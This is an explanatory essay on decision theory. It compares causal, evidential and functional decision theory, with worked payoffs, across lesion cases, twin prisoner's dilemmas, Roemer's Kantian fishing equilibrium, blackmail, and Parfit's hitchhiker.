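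A third reader replies that CDT is right to recommend abstaining, given what the robot knows. A person in the robot's position might notice a warm feeling at the thought of smoking and conclude that they were a smoke-lover, but Demski's robots can't notice such feelings. If they could, a CDT smoke-lover would know it was going to be destroyed, and would smoke.

In the comments, Demski tentatively suggests a rule for choices between two acts. For each act, the agent works out what doing it would reveal about the agent's situation. Holding that information fixed, it calculates how much better the act is than the alternative. It then chooses the act with the larger gain. Under this rule, the robot in the original case smokes. Smoking suggests that the robot is a smoke-lover, so the gain from smoking is −90 − (−100) = 10. Abstaining suggests that it isn't, so the gain from abstaining is 0 − 10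 = −10.

With Paul's original probabilities, this rule gives pressing a gain of −94.5 and refraining a gain of 0 − 9.45 = −9.45, so Paul refrains. In Newcomb's problem, it gives taking both boxes a gain of $1,000 and taking one a loss of $1,000. These are the verdicts Egan wanted, but Demski thinks the rule is too ad hoc. He also says that it makes a smoke-lover smoke in the case where CDT does worse, but he gets this result by putting the gain from abstaining at 0. Abstaining suggests that the robot would survive, so his formula gives it a gain of 0 − (−90) = 90. Smoking has a gain of only 10, so the robot abstains.

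### A lesion that affects nerve and aim

Knowing one's own values doesn't help in the Murder Lesion. Soares and Levinstein use a version from James Joyce in which an agent is deciding whether to shoot a despot called Alfred. The agent cares only about whether life in the country will improve. A hit is worth 10, a miss is worth −30 because it would anger Alfred, and not shooting is worth 0. In the agent's population, 20% of people have a lesion that strengthens their nerve but makes their hands shake. Of those with the lesion, 80% shoot, and they always miss. Of the rest, 10% shoot, and they always hit.

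CDT uses the 20% figure, so it scores shooting at 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 and recommends it. Given that the agent shoots, the chance that it has the lesion is two-thirds, as it was for the smokers, so EDT scores shooting at −16.7 and recommends against it. A CDT agent that revises its beliefs as it deliberates stops when it thinks the chance that it has the lesion is 25%, because shooting then scores 0. With the rates above, it then shoots with a probability of about 32%. Soares and Levinstein say this probability is 25% however strong the correlation is, but that is true only if the correlation is nearly perfect.

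An agent might still learn something from how steady its nerves are. Suppose that everyone with enough nerve shoots. An agent that feels calm enough to shoot then has a two-thirds chance of having the lesion, and CDT also scores shooting at −16.7. Noticing steady nerves therefore changes CDT's recommendation to match EDT's, whereas in the Smoking Lesion, noticing a desire changes EDT's recommendation to match CDT's. The cases differ because smoking adds 10 whether or not the agent has the lesion, while shooting is a gain without the lesion and a loss with it.

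Applying FDT requires more detail about how the lesion works. Soares and Levinstein point out that FDT is a fixed function, so a lesion can't change what it returns for given inputs, only whether the agent does what it recommends. In the version they work out, some people are wired to shoot and others to abstain. The probability of being wired to shoot is x for people with the lesion and 1 − x for people without it. In both groups, the wiring overrides FDT with probability y, so FDT is in control equally often with and without the lesion. Recommending "shoot" raises expected utility by 2(1 − y), so FDT recommends shooting.

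This model doesn't fit the original figures if everyone follows FDT whenever they can. When FDT recommends shooting, the proportions of people with and without the lesion who shoot add up to 2 − y, which is at least 100%. In the original case, the proportions are 80% and 10%, which add up to 90%. Soares and Levinstein acknowledge that filling in the details differently can change the answer.

One alternative that fits the figures exactly is that nobody shoots without deciding to, but many people who decide to shoot lose their nerve. On this account, if 100 people decide to shoot, 16 of the 20 with the lesion shoot and miss, while 8 of the other 80 shoot and hit. The total is 16 × (−30) + 8 × 10 = −400, or −4 per person. Deciding not to shoot gives 0, so FDT recommends abstaining. CDT and EDT also recommend abstaining if the options are decisions rather than completed acts, since a decision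 to shoot is more likely to lead to a miss than to a hit.

Under this alternative, the three theories agree whatever the agent's utilities are. If a hit has utility g and a miss has utility −L, deciding to shoot has an expected utility of 0.08g − 0.16L, so the agent should try to shoot if g is more than twice L.

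## Prisoners and fishers who reason alike but want different things

In the lesion cases, an agent's choice could be evidence about its own condition. A choice can also be evidence about what another agent will choose, most famously in the prisoner's dilemma. According to Douglas Hofstadter's 1983 column *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood discovered the problem at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker named it.

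The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) describes two bank robbers in separate cells. A prosecutor offers each the same deal. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both get light sentences. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the other robber, and confessing counts as defecting. We can represent these outcomes as payoffs, where higher is better.

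| Agent's choice | Payoff if the other cooperates | Payoff if the other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

Suppose each player cares only about their own payoff. Defecting gives a player 2 more if the other cooperates and 1 more if the other defects, so CDT always recommends it. But if both defect, each gets 1, when each could have had 3 if both had cooperated.

### Playing against a twin

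Now suppose the other player is an exact copy of the agent, with the same information, in a separate room. CDT still recommends defecting, because nothing the agent does can affect its twin. Under EDT, cooperating is evidence that the twin will cooperate too, so cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 1. Soares and Levinstein get the same result from FDT, because the twin runs the same algorithm.

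The philosopher David Lewis showed in 1979 that this is Newcomb's problem in another form. With the payoffs that Yudkowsky and Soares use, each player gets $1,000,000 if the other cooperates, and defecting adds $1,000 to whatever the player gets. The twin's cooperation corresponds to the million in the opaque box, and defecting corresponds to taking the extra thousand.

Cooperating can be the better choice even if the other player isn't a perfect copy. If the other player makes the same choice as the agent with probability m, whichever choice that is, cooperating is worth 3m and defecting is worth m + 5(1 − m). Cooperating is better when m is above 5/7, or about 71%. With Yudkowsky and Soares's payoffs, the threshold is 50.05%. *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* uses payoffs of 5, 3, 2 and 0, which raise the threshold to about 83% because mutual defection is less bad.

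Hofstadter argued that the players needn't be copies, provided they are both rational and know it. They face the same problem, and if that problem has a rational answer, the answer is the same for both. They will therefore either both cooperate or both defect. Both prefer mutual cooperation, so a rational player should cooperate. Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality.

The economist Ken Binmore rejects the argument. In *Why do people cooperate?* (2006), he asks what a player can do in any game except make the best reply to the strategies the others have chosen. Elsewhere, he calls the argument for cooperating the "Symmetry Fallacy" and credits the psychologist Anatole Rapoport with inventing it. Binmore's objection is that the argument confuses one shared choice with two independent ones. If rational players always choose alike, they will either both cooperate or both defect,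 but neither can pick between those two results, because each picks only their own act. If the rational act is to defect, both will defect, and they will still have chosen alike.

This is a good objection to any argument that relies on symmetry alone, because symmetry doesn't tell us which act is rational. It is less effective against FDT, which has a separate reason for treating the two choices as linked. When an agent plays an exact copy of itself, one can't cooperate while the other defects. CDT compares acts by imagining that this happens, which defenders of FDT think is a mistake. Binmore's best replies also hold the other player's strategy fixed, so this is the same disagreement we saw in Newcomb's problem. Hofstadter's argument is harder to defend, because two strangers can both be rational without running the same algorithm.

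### Whether an agent's wants are part of its algorithm

If cooperation depends on two agents running the same algorithm, we need to know whether agents who want different things can do that. Soares and Levinstein describe agents as instances of a decision algorithm "combined with credences and utilities". But they write the function that the algorithm computes as fdt(p, g), where p is the agent's probabilities and g is a graph of what depends on what. The utilities appear only later, in the sum that the agent maximises.

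This notation can't be complete. If two people have the same p and g, fdt(p, g) must return the same act for both, but the sailor and her neighbour had the same beliefs about the boat and should choose differently. Utilities must therefore be either a fixed part of the function or another input.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a decision function as a set of rules for "taking a set of beliefs and goals and selecting an action", which makes goals an input. In their equations, utility is a variable in the agent's model of the world, and that model is an input to FDT. So agents with different utilities give FDT different inputs in their version, too.

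Suppose first that an agent's utilities are a fixed part of its algorithm. Two agents with different utilities then run different algorithms, even if they otherwise reason alike. When one supposes that its own algorithm returns "cooperate", it has no reason to suppose anything new about the other, so it should defect, as a CDT agent would. Avoiding this conclusion requires a theory in which the outputs of similar algorithms vary together. Soares and Levinstein say that FDT needs such a theory and that nobody has a full one yet.

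Making utilities an input doesn't solve the problem, because both agents would then run the same function on different inputs. Yudkowsky and Soares compare an agent and its predictor to two calculators that both work out 6288 + 1048 and so must agree. If one calculator were working out 6288 + 1049 instead, supposing that the other displayed a different total wouldn't tell us what the first would display. Soares and Levinstein claim only that copies of a function vary together when they have the same input.

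Agents with different utilities can still share a computation if the differences disappear before the last step. For example, their decision function might first reduce any situation to a table of the agent's own payoffs and then choose an act from the table. If two agents want different things but end up with the same table, the last step has the same input for both. Each can then suppose that this step returns "cooperate" and conclude that the other will cooperate too.

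Choosing a policy, as UDT does, doesn't remove the need for this. Suppose the two agents try to choose a single policy that assigns an act to each possible utility function. Each would prefer the policy under which its own type defects and the other type cooperates, so they would choose different policies unless they also agreed on how much each type's wants should count, as the distant agents in a later section do.

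### Different goods, and spite

Even exact twins disagree about outcomes if each wants money for itself, because each would rather get a given dollar than have the other get it. But they share a description of what they want, "as much money as possible for me", and this is enough to give them the same payoff table.

The same is true of two selfish agents who want different goods. Suppose one wants only tea and the other only coffee, and the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0 packets of tea for the first and the same numbers of jars of coffee for the second. If they choose from the table by the same computation, both cooperate, and they get three packets of tea and three jars of coffee instead of one of each. We don't need to know how many jars are worth a packet, because each agent compares only its own payoffs.

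Differences in utility can still undermine cooperation when the two agents' choices aren't certain to match. Suppose the coffee-drinker values defecting against a cooperator at 10 instead of 5. He should then cooperate only if the chance of a match is above 10/12, or about 83%, while the tea-drinker needs only 71%. If both initially put the chance at 80%, she should cooperate and he should defect. Once she works this out, she no longer has any reason to expect a match and should defect as well. Two agents who use the same rule therefore can't assume that they will choose alike, and have to check that the rule gives them both the same answer.

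A spiteful agent's utility is its own payoff minus the other player's. Mutual cooperation gives it 3 − 3 = 0, and mutual defection gives it 1 − 1 = 0. It gets 5 if it defects while the other player cooperates, and −5 if the roles are reversed. When it plays an exact twin, only the two matching results are possible, so EDT and FDT give it no reason to prefer either act. If there is any chance that the twin will choose differently, the agent should defect, because a mismatch then gives it 5 rather than −5.

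Two such agents have nothing to gain from coordinating, because any gain for one is an equal loss for the other. Milder spite makes cooperation harder but doesn't rule it out. An agent that subtracts half of the other player's payoff from its own gets 1.5 from mutual cooperation and 0.5 from mutual defection. It should cooperate with a player like itself when the chance that both make the same choice is above 88%. An agent that subtracts twice the other player's payoff gets −3 from mutual cooperation and −1 from mutual defection, so it should defect even against an exact twin.

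Spite can also lower the payoff of a spiteful agent's opponent. Suppose a selfish agent and a spiteful one both follow FDT, each knows what the other wants, and there is a small chance of error in their choices. Under FDT, the spiteful agent defects. The selfish agent can predict this, so it defects too and gets 1, instead of the 3 it would have got against someone who wanted tea or coffee.

We can see which twins benefit from FDT by comparing each pair with a pair who have the same wants but follow CDT. Selfish twins get 3 each under FDT and 1 each under CDT. Spiteful twins get 0 under both theories. Twins who hate money have utilities of −5, −3, −1 and 0, and under each theory they do the opposite of what selfish twins do. Under CDT they both cooperate, because cooperating always leaves an agent with less money, and each scores −3. Under FDT they both defect, and each scores −1. FDT therefore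 helps both the selfish twins and the money-haters, but it can't help the spiteful twins, because no outcome is better for both of them.

### One rule for fishers with different costs

So far the agents have had only two acts to choose from, and those who gained by matching did so by performing the same one. But people with different wants should often do different amounts of something, and then it is less clear what acting alike would mean. The economist John Roemer has proposed a rule for such cases. In *Kantian Equilibrium* (2010), he names it after the philosopher Immanuel Kant, who thought we should act only on principles that we could will everyone to follow.

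*A theory of cooperation in games with an application to market socialism* (Roemer, 2019) begins with games in which everyone has the same payoffs. Each player plays the strategy they would like everybody to play. In the prisoner's dilemma above, they cooperate, even though each considers only their own payoff. Many economists explain cooperation by assuming that people also want other things, such as fairness or a warm glow from helping, whereas Roemer keeps what people want the same and changes how they choose.

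Sometimes the best choice is to cooperate most of the time rather than always. Suppose we raise the payoff for defecting against a cooperator from 5 to 7 and let the players randomize independently. If both cooperate with probability p, each expects 1 + 5p − 3p². This is highest when p is 5/6, at about 3.08, whereas certain cooperation gives 3. The risk of an occasional mismatch is worthwhile for both players because a mismatch gives one of them 7.

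The question gets harder when people differ. Suppose Anna and Boris fish the same lake, with efforts E₁ and E₂ and a total effort of E. Each unit of effort catches 12 − E fish, so the more either of them fishes, the less each unit catches for both. Their payoffs, measured in fish, are

Eᵢ(12 − E) − cᵢEᵢ²/2

where the last term is the cost of the effort. For Anna, c is 1. Boris finds fishing twice as tiring, so for him c is 2.

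If each makes the best reply to the other's effort, they reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing their own effort alone. Anna's best reply satisfies 12 = 3E₁ + E₂ and Boris's satisfies 12 = E₁ + 4E₂, so her effort is about 3.27 and his is about 2.18. Both fish too much, because each ignores how their effort reduces the other's catch. Economists call this the tragedy of the commons.

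Asking what everyone should do no longer solves the problem, because Anna would like them both to fish 2.4 units and Boris would prefer 2. Roemer instead has each of them ask, "Would I be better off if we both scaled our current efforts up or down by the same proportion?" They are in a Kantian equilibrium when neither would want any such change.

If both multiply their efforts by r, fisher i gets

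rEᵢ(12 − rE) − cᵢr²Eᵢ²/2

and in equilibrium this must be highest at r = 1 for both of them. Taking the slope with respect to r at that point, setting it to zero and dividing by Eᵢ gives

12 − 2E = cᵢEᵢ

The left-hand side is the same for both fishers, so E₁ = 2E₂. Putting this back into the equation gives efforts of 3 for Anna and 1.5 for Boris, with payoffs of 18 and 9. If both fished 10% more or 10% less, Anna's payoff would fall to 17.82 and Boris's to 8.91, so neither wants both efforts scaled up or down.

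Anna and Boris follow the same rule, but Anna fishes twice as much as Boris because their costs differ. Their combined payoff rises from about 25.6 in the Nash equilibrium to 27, the most any pair of efforts can produce. But Boris's payoff falls from about 9.5 to 9. His loss is surprising, since each fisher who follows the rule considers only their own good.

Anna and Boris would both gain if each cut back by 15% from their Nash efforts. Anna would then get about 16.6 and Boris about 10.2. But Boris would want them both to cut back further and Anna wouldn't, so this wouldn't be a Kantian equilibrium. They agree on the scale only when the last bit of effort is equally hard for both, which requires Anna to do two-thirds of the fishing. This is efficient because effort is easier for her, but it leaves Boris with a smaller share of the catch.

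Roemer proves that in a fishing economy of this kind, a Kantian equilibrium in which everybody fishes is Pareto efficient. This means that nobody could be made better off, even by redistributing the fish, without making somebody else worse off. Some people may still be worse off than they would have been under another rule. If Anna handed Boris one fish, leaving her with 17 and him with 10, both would do better than in the Nash equilibrium, but Roemer's rule doesn't require her to do so.

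Anna and Boris would choose efforts of 3 and 1.5 whether they were selfish people following Roemer's rule or generous people making best replies to maximise their combined payoff, so an observer couldn't tell which they were from their efforts. Roemer shows that the two explanations always fit equally well when everyone has the same payoffs, but generally don't when people's preferences differ. They do here only because both fishers' payoffs are in fish and are equally easy to transfer.

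### What counts as acting alike

Roemer's rule links the choices of agents who run the same function but have different utilities, which FDT does not do. Under the rule, if Anna supposes that she will fish 10% more, she must suppose that Boris will also fish 10% more. But this link is an assumption about which hypothetical changes to consider, and doesn't follow from how Anna and Boris reason.

Roemer also considers another link, in which agents ask whether everyone should add or subtract the same amount of effort. In his example, hunters share their catch equally, and one who would like a two-hour nap asks how he would feel if everybody took one. If Anna and Boris ask this kind of question, the condition for equilibrium becomes 12 − E = (2 + cᵢ)Eᵢ, and the results change.

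| How the fishers choose | Anna's effort | Boris's effort | Anna's payoff | Boris's payoff | Combined payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best reply to the other's effort | 3.27 | 2.18 | 16.1 | 9.5 | 25.6 |
| Scale both efforts by the same proportion | 3 | 1.5 | 18 | 9 | 27 |
| Change both efforts by the same amount | 2.53 | 1.89 | 16.0 | 10.8 | 26.7 |

Boris now gains and Anna loses slightly. A change of one unit is a much larger share of Boris's effort than of Anna's, so they have different reasons to cut back under the two questions. Both versions treat the fishers symmetrically, but scaling favours Anna and adding favours Boris. A rule of this kind therefore favours some people over others, even when everybody follows it and it ignores who they are.

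Roemer has a reason to prefer scaling here. When fishers keep what they catch, scaling leads to an efficient result whatever their preferences, while adding can be inefficient, as the lower combined payoff here indicates. When people share everything equally, adding is the efficient choice. He proves that a version of the rule can guarantee efficiency for all preferences only if the group divides its output by effort, equally, or by certain mixtures of the two. But efficiency doesn't settle what Boris should accept, and he has a selfish reason to propose adding if he can choose which question they both ask.

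Roemer's main application is taxation. Suppose a worker earns $100 a day, pays 40% in tax, and lives in a large country where the government divides the revenue equally. If she imagines that only she works an extra day, she expects to keep about $60. If she imagines that everyone does, she also expects her share of the revenue to rise by $40, so she weighs her effort against the full $100. Workers with different tastes for leisure will still work different hours. But Roemer shows that if they all reason in the second way, the tax doesn't discourage useful work, however high the rate.

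He doesn't claim that people already think like this. He considers it natural to ask what everybody should do in a symmetric game, but not to ask about scaling or adding. He recommends these last two questions to groups as a way to solve their problems. A planner would also need to know Anna's and Boris's preferences to recommend efforts to them, unless the fishers could find the equilibrium themselves.

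### When some fishers don't follow the rule

FDT and Roemer's rule also differ in why an agent should expect others to cooperate. An FDT agent expects its twin to cooperate because they run the same algorithm. Roemer's agents need to trust each other, which he thinks has to come from experience or a shared culture. He accepts that the Nash equilibrium is the rational result when people with no such background really play a game only once. So he agrees with Binmore about strangers, but he thinks few real situations are like that.

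Suppose Anna follows the scaling rule but Boris makes his best reply to whatever she does. If Anna imagines only followers of the rule changing their effort, she imagines only her own effort changing, and the result is the Nash equilibrium. If she imagines both of them scaling, they each fish 2.4 units, and Anna gets 14.4 while Boris gets 11.5. If their roles are reversed, Anna fishes 3.6 units and Boris fishes 1.2. The next table gives Anna's payoff and then Boris's for each combination.

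| | Boris follows the scaling rule | Boris makes his best reply |
|---|---|---|
| Anna follows the scaling rule | 18 and 9 | 14.4 and 11.5 |
| Anna makes her best reply | 19.4 and 7.2 | 16.1 and 9.5 |

Each of them does better by making best replies, whatever the other does, so both are tempted to reject the scaling rule, just as players in a prisoner's dilemma are tempted to defect. But in a prisoner's dilemma both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, whereas Anna would like them both to commit to the scaling rule and Boris would rather they both refused, unless she compensates him.

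In larger groups, people who follow the rule may be able to tolerate some who don't. *A Dynamic Game with Interaction between Kantian Players and Nashian Players* (2019) models a resource that both kinds of people exploit indefinitely. If a large enough share of them are Kantians, who follow the rule, they greatly reduce overuse, even though nobody punishes the Nashians.

*Group Size, Kant-Nash Interaction, and Public Goods* (Lamprecht, 2025) studies communities that pay for something everyone can use, such as a park. The Kantians in the model imagine everybody contributing as they do, including people who make best replies. A larger group therefore makes the park look cheaper to each Kantian, even if the newcomer will contribute less than they imagine. As a result, admitting someone who contributes but doesn't follow the Kantian rule can leave the Kantians worse off.

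Roemer thinks many people follow the rule only if enough others do. Someone might recycle, for example, only after hearing that half of the neighbourhood does. Cooperation that depends on such people can collapse quickly. In a strike by ten workers, one might strike only if all nine others do, another only if at least eight others do, and so on, down to a ninth worker who needs just one other. The tenth will strike only under threat. If the threat disappears and he returns to work, the worker who needed all nine others goes back too, then the worker who needed eight, and so on until nobody is on strike. Roemer concludes that a strike may need penalties to deter a few people from working, even if most strikers aren't motivated by fear of punishment.

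Binmore reads the evidence differently. In experiments, slightly more than half of people cooperate the first time they play a prisoner's dilemma. He thinks they are applying habits from daily life, where they meet the same people again and can punish anyone who cheats. In related games, people choose how much to contribute to a common fund, and about 90% end up contributing nothing once they have gained experience playing with new partners each time. He takes this as evidence that people learn to make best replies.

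But people who cooperate only when enough others do would also stop contributing after meeting several partners who gave nothing. We therefore can't tell from the final 90% how many were selfish from the start and how many had lost trust. Roemer's examples are also inconclusive. He points out that many people recycle when nobody is watching and pay more of their taxes than the small risk of a fine would explain, but they might do so out of habit or concern for others. Binmore expects that if the tax authorities stopped their audits, people would learn to cheat and there would soon be too little money for public services. Roemer could accept that prediction, since a few unpunished cheats may be enough to make everyone else stop paying.

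## Blackmail and the selfish twin: changing what an agent wants instead of how it decides

Roemer's fishers keep their selfish wants and change how they choose. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz suggests changing what agents want instead. He accepts that agents who refuse blackmail and cooperate with their twins often do well, but he thinks they needn't follow FDT to do so. A CDT agent will cooperate with its twin if it cares enough about the twin, and will defy a blackmailer if it is proud enough. If Schwarz wanted to design a successful agent for a world like ours, he would build a CDT agent that cares what happens to others.

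### How much a prisoner must care about her twin

In Schwarz's version of the twin prisoner's dilemma, each prisoner gets one year if both stay silent and five years if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. Schwarz says that staying silent becomes the dominant option for a prisoner who cares about her twin's sentence as much as her own. To check this, suppose her utility is

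−(her own years) − w × (her twin's years)

where w is 0 if she is selfish and 1 if she cares about both sentences equally.

If her twin stays silent, her own silence is worth −1 − w and confessing is worth −10w, so silence is better when w is above 1/9. If her twin confesses, silence is worth −10 and confessing is worth −5 − 5w, so silence is better only when w is above 1, which means she cares more about her twin than about herself. If she cares about them both equally and her twin confesses, her choice makes no difference, because they will serve ten years in total either way. Silence is therefore only weakly dominant for her, meaning it is sometimes better than confessing and never worse. CDT still recommends it, provided she thinks there is some chance that her twin will stay silent.

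A prisoner who cares less than this also needs some trust in her twin. CDT recommends silence when the probability p that her twin stays silent is above 5(1 − w)/(4 + 4w).

| Weight on the twin's sentence (w) | When CDT recommends silence |
|---|---|
| 0 | Never |
| 0.25 | When the twin is more than 75% likely to stay silent |
| 0.5 | When the twin is more than 42% likely to stay silent |
| 1 | When there is any chance that the twin will stay silent |

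Suppose two CDT twins both have a w of 0.5. If each thinks the other will probably stay silent, both stay silent and serve one year each. If each expects the other to confess, both confess and serve five years each, even though they care a good deal about one another.

Under FDT, a prisoner with an exact twin doesn't need to care about her twin or trust her. Silence scores −(1 + w) and confessing scores −5(1 + w), so she should stay silent whenever w is above −1, even if she is mildly spiteful.

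Concern can also lengthen a prisoner's sentence when her partner isn't a twin. Suppose she has a w of 2 towards everybody, and her partner is a stranger who she knows will confess. Silence scores −10 and confessing scores −15, so she stays silent and serves ten years while he goes free. A selfish FDT agent would confess and serve five.

### Pride and blackmail

Schwarz's other example is about Donald, who has a guilty secret, and Stormy, who has discovered it. If she reveals it, she also exposes herself as a blackmailer, so they both suffer. Donald minds exposure more than paying her, so under CDT he should pay. Stormy can work this out, which gives her a reason to blackmail him. But if she knows that Donald would rather they both suffer than pay her, she has no reason to try.

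Yudkowsky and Soares give figures for a similar case from Soares and Fallenstein. A blackmailer writes a program that will publish a secret unless the agent sends her $1,000 within a day. Publication would cost her and the agent $1,000,000 each, and she can't stop the program once it is running. She therefore runs it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. CDT and EDT agents do pay, because once the program is running they must lose either $1,000 or $1,000,000.

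A CDT agent would refuse to pay if its pride in defying the blackmailer were worth more than $999,000 to it, or if it were spiteful enough. Suppose the agent subtracts s times her gains from its own, so that her losses please it. Paying is then worth −1,000 − 1,000s and refusing is worth −1,000,000 + 1,000,000s, so it refuses if s is above 0.998. The fully spiteful agent in the last section (s = 1) could gain nothing by coordinating with its twin, but its spite would protect it from this blackmailer.

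A selfish FDT agent refuses without any pride or spite. If its algorithm returns "pay", she always blackmails it and it always loses $1,000. If its algorithm returns "refuse", she blackmails it only when she predicts wrongly. Suppose she makes this mistake 0.09% of the time. Refusing then costs $900 on average, so the agent refuses even when it has the letter in its hand. It should pay if her error rate is above 0.1%. (Yudkowsky and Soares say that it would pay at 0.011%, but by their own reasoning this should be 0.11%, at which refusing costs $1,100 on average.)

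The threshold is the payment divided by the loss, so it depends on the agent's utilities. For someone who minds exposure ten times as much, it is 0.01%. In Schwarz's most forceful example, a blackmailer demands $1 from someone whom exposure would ruin. Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, a selfish FDT agent refuses only if the blackmailer makes fewer than one mistake in a million. One reader presents this kind of sensitivity as an answer to Schwarz. Schwarz replies that a blackmailer could still be reliable enough for FDT to recommend refusing, which is all his example requires.

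Pride and FDT give different results when a blackmailer threatens people at random. A selfish FDT agent pays her, because its choice doesn't affect whether she threatens it. The proud CDT agent refuses and loses $1,000,000.

Another case from Soares and Fallenstein involves a homeowner who has heard a rumour that she has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor who knows the truth sends her a letter asking for $1,000 if and only if exactly one of two things is true: she has no termites and will pay, or she has termites and won't pay. Once she has the letter, paying is conclusive evidence that she has no termites, so EDT recommends paying. But paying doesn't affect whether she has termites, so CDT and FDT both recommend refusing, even if she has no pride. An EDT agent would refuse only if her pride were worth more than $999,000 to her.

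### Where concern and pride don't help

Yudkowsky and Soares judge a decision theory mainly by how much utility its followers get in fair problems. They say it would be great news if a beloved daughter followed FDT, since she would get more of what she wants. They would find it strange if the correct theory were one we wanted to hide from people we love.

Schwarz replies that the comparison depends on how we measure success and what the agents care about. Someone who has already received a threat does better by following CDT. Over a lifetime, FDT agents benefit from receiving fewer threats, but so do vengeful CDT agents. He accepts that purely selfish agents might do better over their lives with FDT in a world like ours, but he doesn't think this makes FDT's advice rational. He prefers to ask which theory gives better results across a wide range of decision problems, however the agent came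 to face them. He also doubts that restricting the test to fair problems will settle the matter. A defender of CDT can call Newcomb's problem unfair, since the result depends on what is already in the opaque box, which the agent can't control.

Schwarz also describes a case in which FDT agents seem to do worse. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. Suppose a happy, childless life is worth 10 to him, a miserable life 8 and never existing 0. Let q be the probability that he wouldn't exist if FDT recommended against having children. Under FDT, having children scores 8 and not having them scores 10(1 − q), so he should have them if q is above 20%. Under CDT, he stays childless and gets 10. One reader objects that the comparison is unfair, because the FDT agent might not have existed otherwise.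 The result also depends on an indexical value, his wish to exist. If he thought that never existing was no worse than a miserable life, he would stay childless under FDT too.

A different reader objects that adding things to the utility function to make up for a poor decision theory blurs the line between goals and strategies, and leaves no standard for judging decision theories. This is a good objection if we are asking which agents a decision theory helps. A selfish CDT prisoner spends five years in prison, and it doesn't help her to learn that she and her twin would each have spent one if they had cared about each other. Caring about her twin would change her goals without giving her a better way to reach her current ones. But Schwarz is claiming that we can explain and produce the successful behaviour without FDT, not that CDT serves selfish prisoners well.

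Schwarz's remedy doesn't cover Newcomb's problem, where the agent has nobody to care for or defy. He says that his caring CDT agent would still take both boxes, but adds that such problems practically never arise in worlds like ours. Yudkowsky and Soares think they are common, and expect them to become more common among AI systems, since programs are easier to copy and predict than people. We could make a CDT agent want to leave $1,000 behind, but it would then do so even when no predictor was involved.

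Concern for others doesn't help in Death in Damascus either. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, Death predicts perfectly and fleeing to Aleppo costs $1,000. An FDT agent accepts that it will die wherever it goes, and saves the money by staying. A CDT agent that deliberates until its beliefs settle goes to Aleppo with a probability of 49.95%, so it wastes about $500 on average. It also won't pay $1 for a truly random coin that would give it a 50% chance of escaping, because it chooses as if it already had that chance.

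Caring about others can make a CDT agent more willing to cooperate, but it may not be enough. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine ten people who each receive $1,000,000 if all ten vote, but voting costs each of them $1,000. A selfish CDT agent votes only if she thinks there is more than a 0.1% chance that the other nine will vote. If she cares equally about all ten, the threshold falls to 0.01%, but she still stays at home if she is sure that the others will stay at home. FDT agents who know that they all reason alike will all vote, however selfish they are.

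In the comments on his post, Schwarz adapts a reader's example about autopilots into a case he finds perplexing. Three pilots control a plane by majority vote, and they know that they all reason alike from the same data. We can add the assumption that they disagree only if something has gone wrong with one of them, in which case it is safest to divert to the nearest airport. A pilot's vote makes a difference only if the other two disagree, so under CDT each should vote to divert. The plane then diverts even when nothing is wrong. The pilots can't avoid this by caring more about each other, because they already want the same result. Schwarz concedes that this looks like a Newcomb-type problem that would be fairly easy to set up.

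### Parfit's hitchhiker

A traveller is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the deal but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. For the traveller, being left to die is as bad as losing $1,000,000.

A CDT or EDT agent has nothing to gain by paying once it reaches the city. It knows in advance that it won't pay, so it can't honestly promise to, and the driver almost always leaves it behind. An FDT agent pays because it compares the expected losses of an agent that pays and one that doesn't. If the driver is equally accurate about both, an agent that pays expects to lose 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990, while one that doesn't expects to lose 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000.

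*Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?* offers two explanations for why a traveller might pay the driver, in a version where the driver is a perfect predictor who wants only one cent. She may care about the driver, and value the driver's having the money more than keeping it herself. Or she may care only about herself but have a decision procedure that gets people rescued from the desert. The post calls these explanations "observationally equivalent" and prefers the second, because that explanation doesn't assume she cares about the driver for the driver's own sake. It makes the same comparison for parents, whose sacrifices could come from love or from a selfish utility function combined with a decision procedure that natural selection has favoured.

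The first reader to reply prefers the opposite explanation. He supposes that evolution gave people an ordinary decision theory, then adjusted their utility functions so that they dislike breaking promises, and gave them body language that makes them poor liars. The traveller promises to pay, the driver can see that she means it, and she later pays because breaking her word would be worse than losing the money. The post argues that its own explanation makes fewer assumptions, but this reader's doesn't need an unusual decision procedure, so it is hard to say which is simpler.

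The explanations are equivalent only in the original case. If we change the driver, they predict different behaviour once the traveller reaches the city.

| What the driver does | Selfish FDT agent | CDT agent who values the driver's money above her own | CDT agent who hates breaking promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescues people whose promise to pay looks sincere | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| Rescues everyone who promises, sincerely or not | Keeps the money | Pays | Pays |
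| Rescues people who she predicts will pay, without asking for a promise | Pays | Pays | Keeps the money |
| Rescues people whose promise to burn $1,000 looks sincere | Burns it | Keeps the money | Burns it |

An observer could also tell them apart by how much they would pay the driver. Someone who would give up $5,000 to avoid breaking a promise would pay up to that amount, whereas a selfish FDT agent would pay almost $990,000.

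Yudkowsky and Soares point out that many people would pay the driver but would take both boxes in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent. The predictor fills the second box only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind after seeing that both boxes are full. Since the two problems have the same structure, Yudkowsky and Soares attribute the difference to framing, or to the feeling that not paying betrays someone who saved your life. But a CDT agent who hates breaking promises would make the same choices as these people, while an FDT agent would pay the driver and take only one box. The intuitions therefore fit Schwarz's picture of people slightly better, although people's answers to a thought experiment are weak evidence of how they choose.

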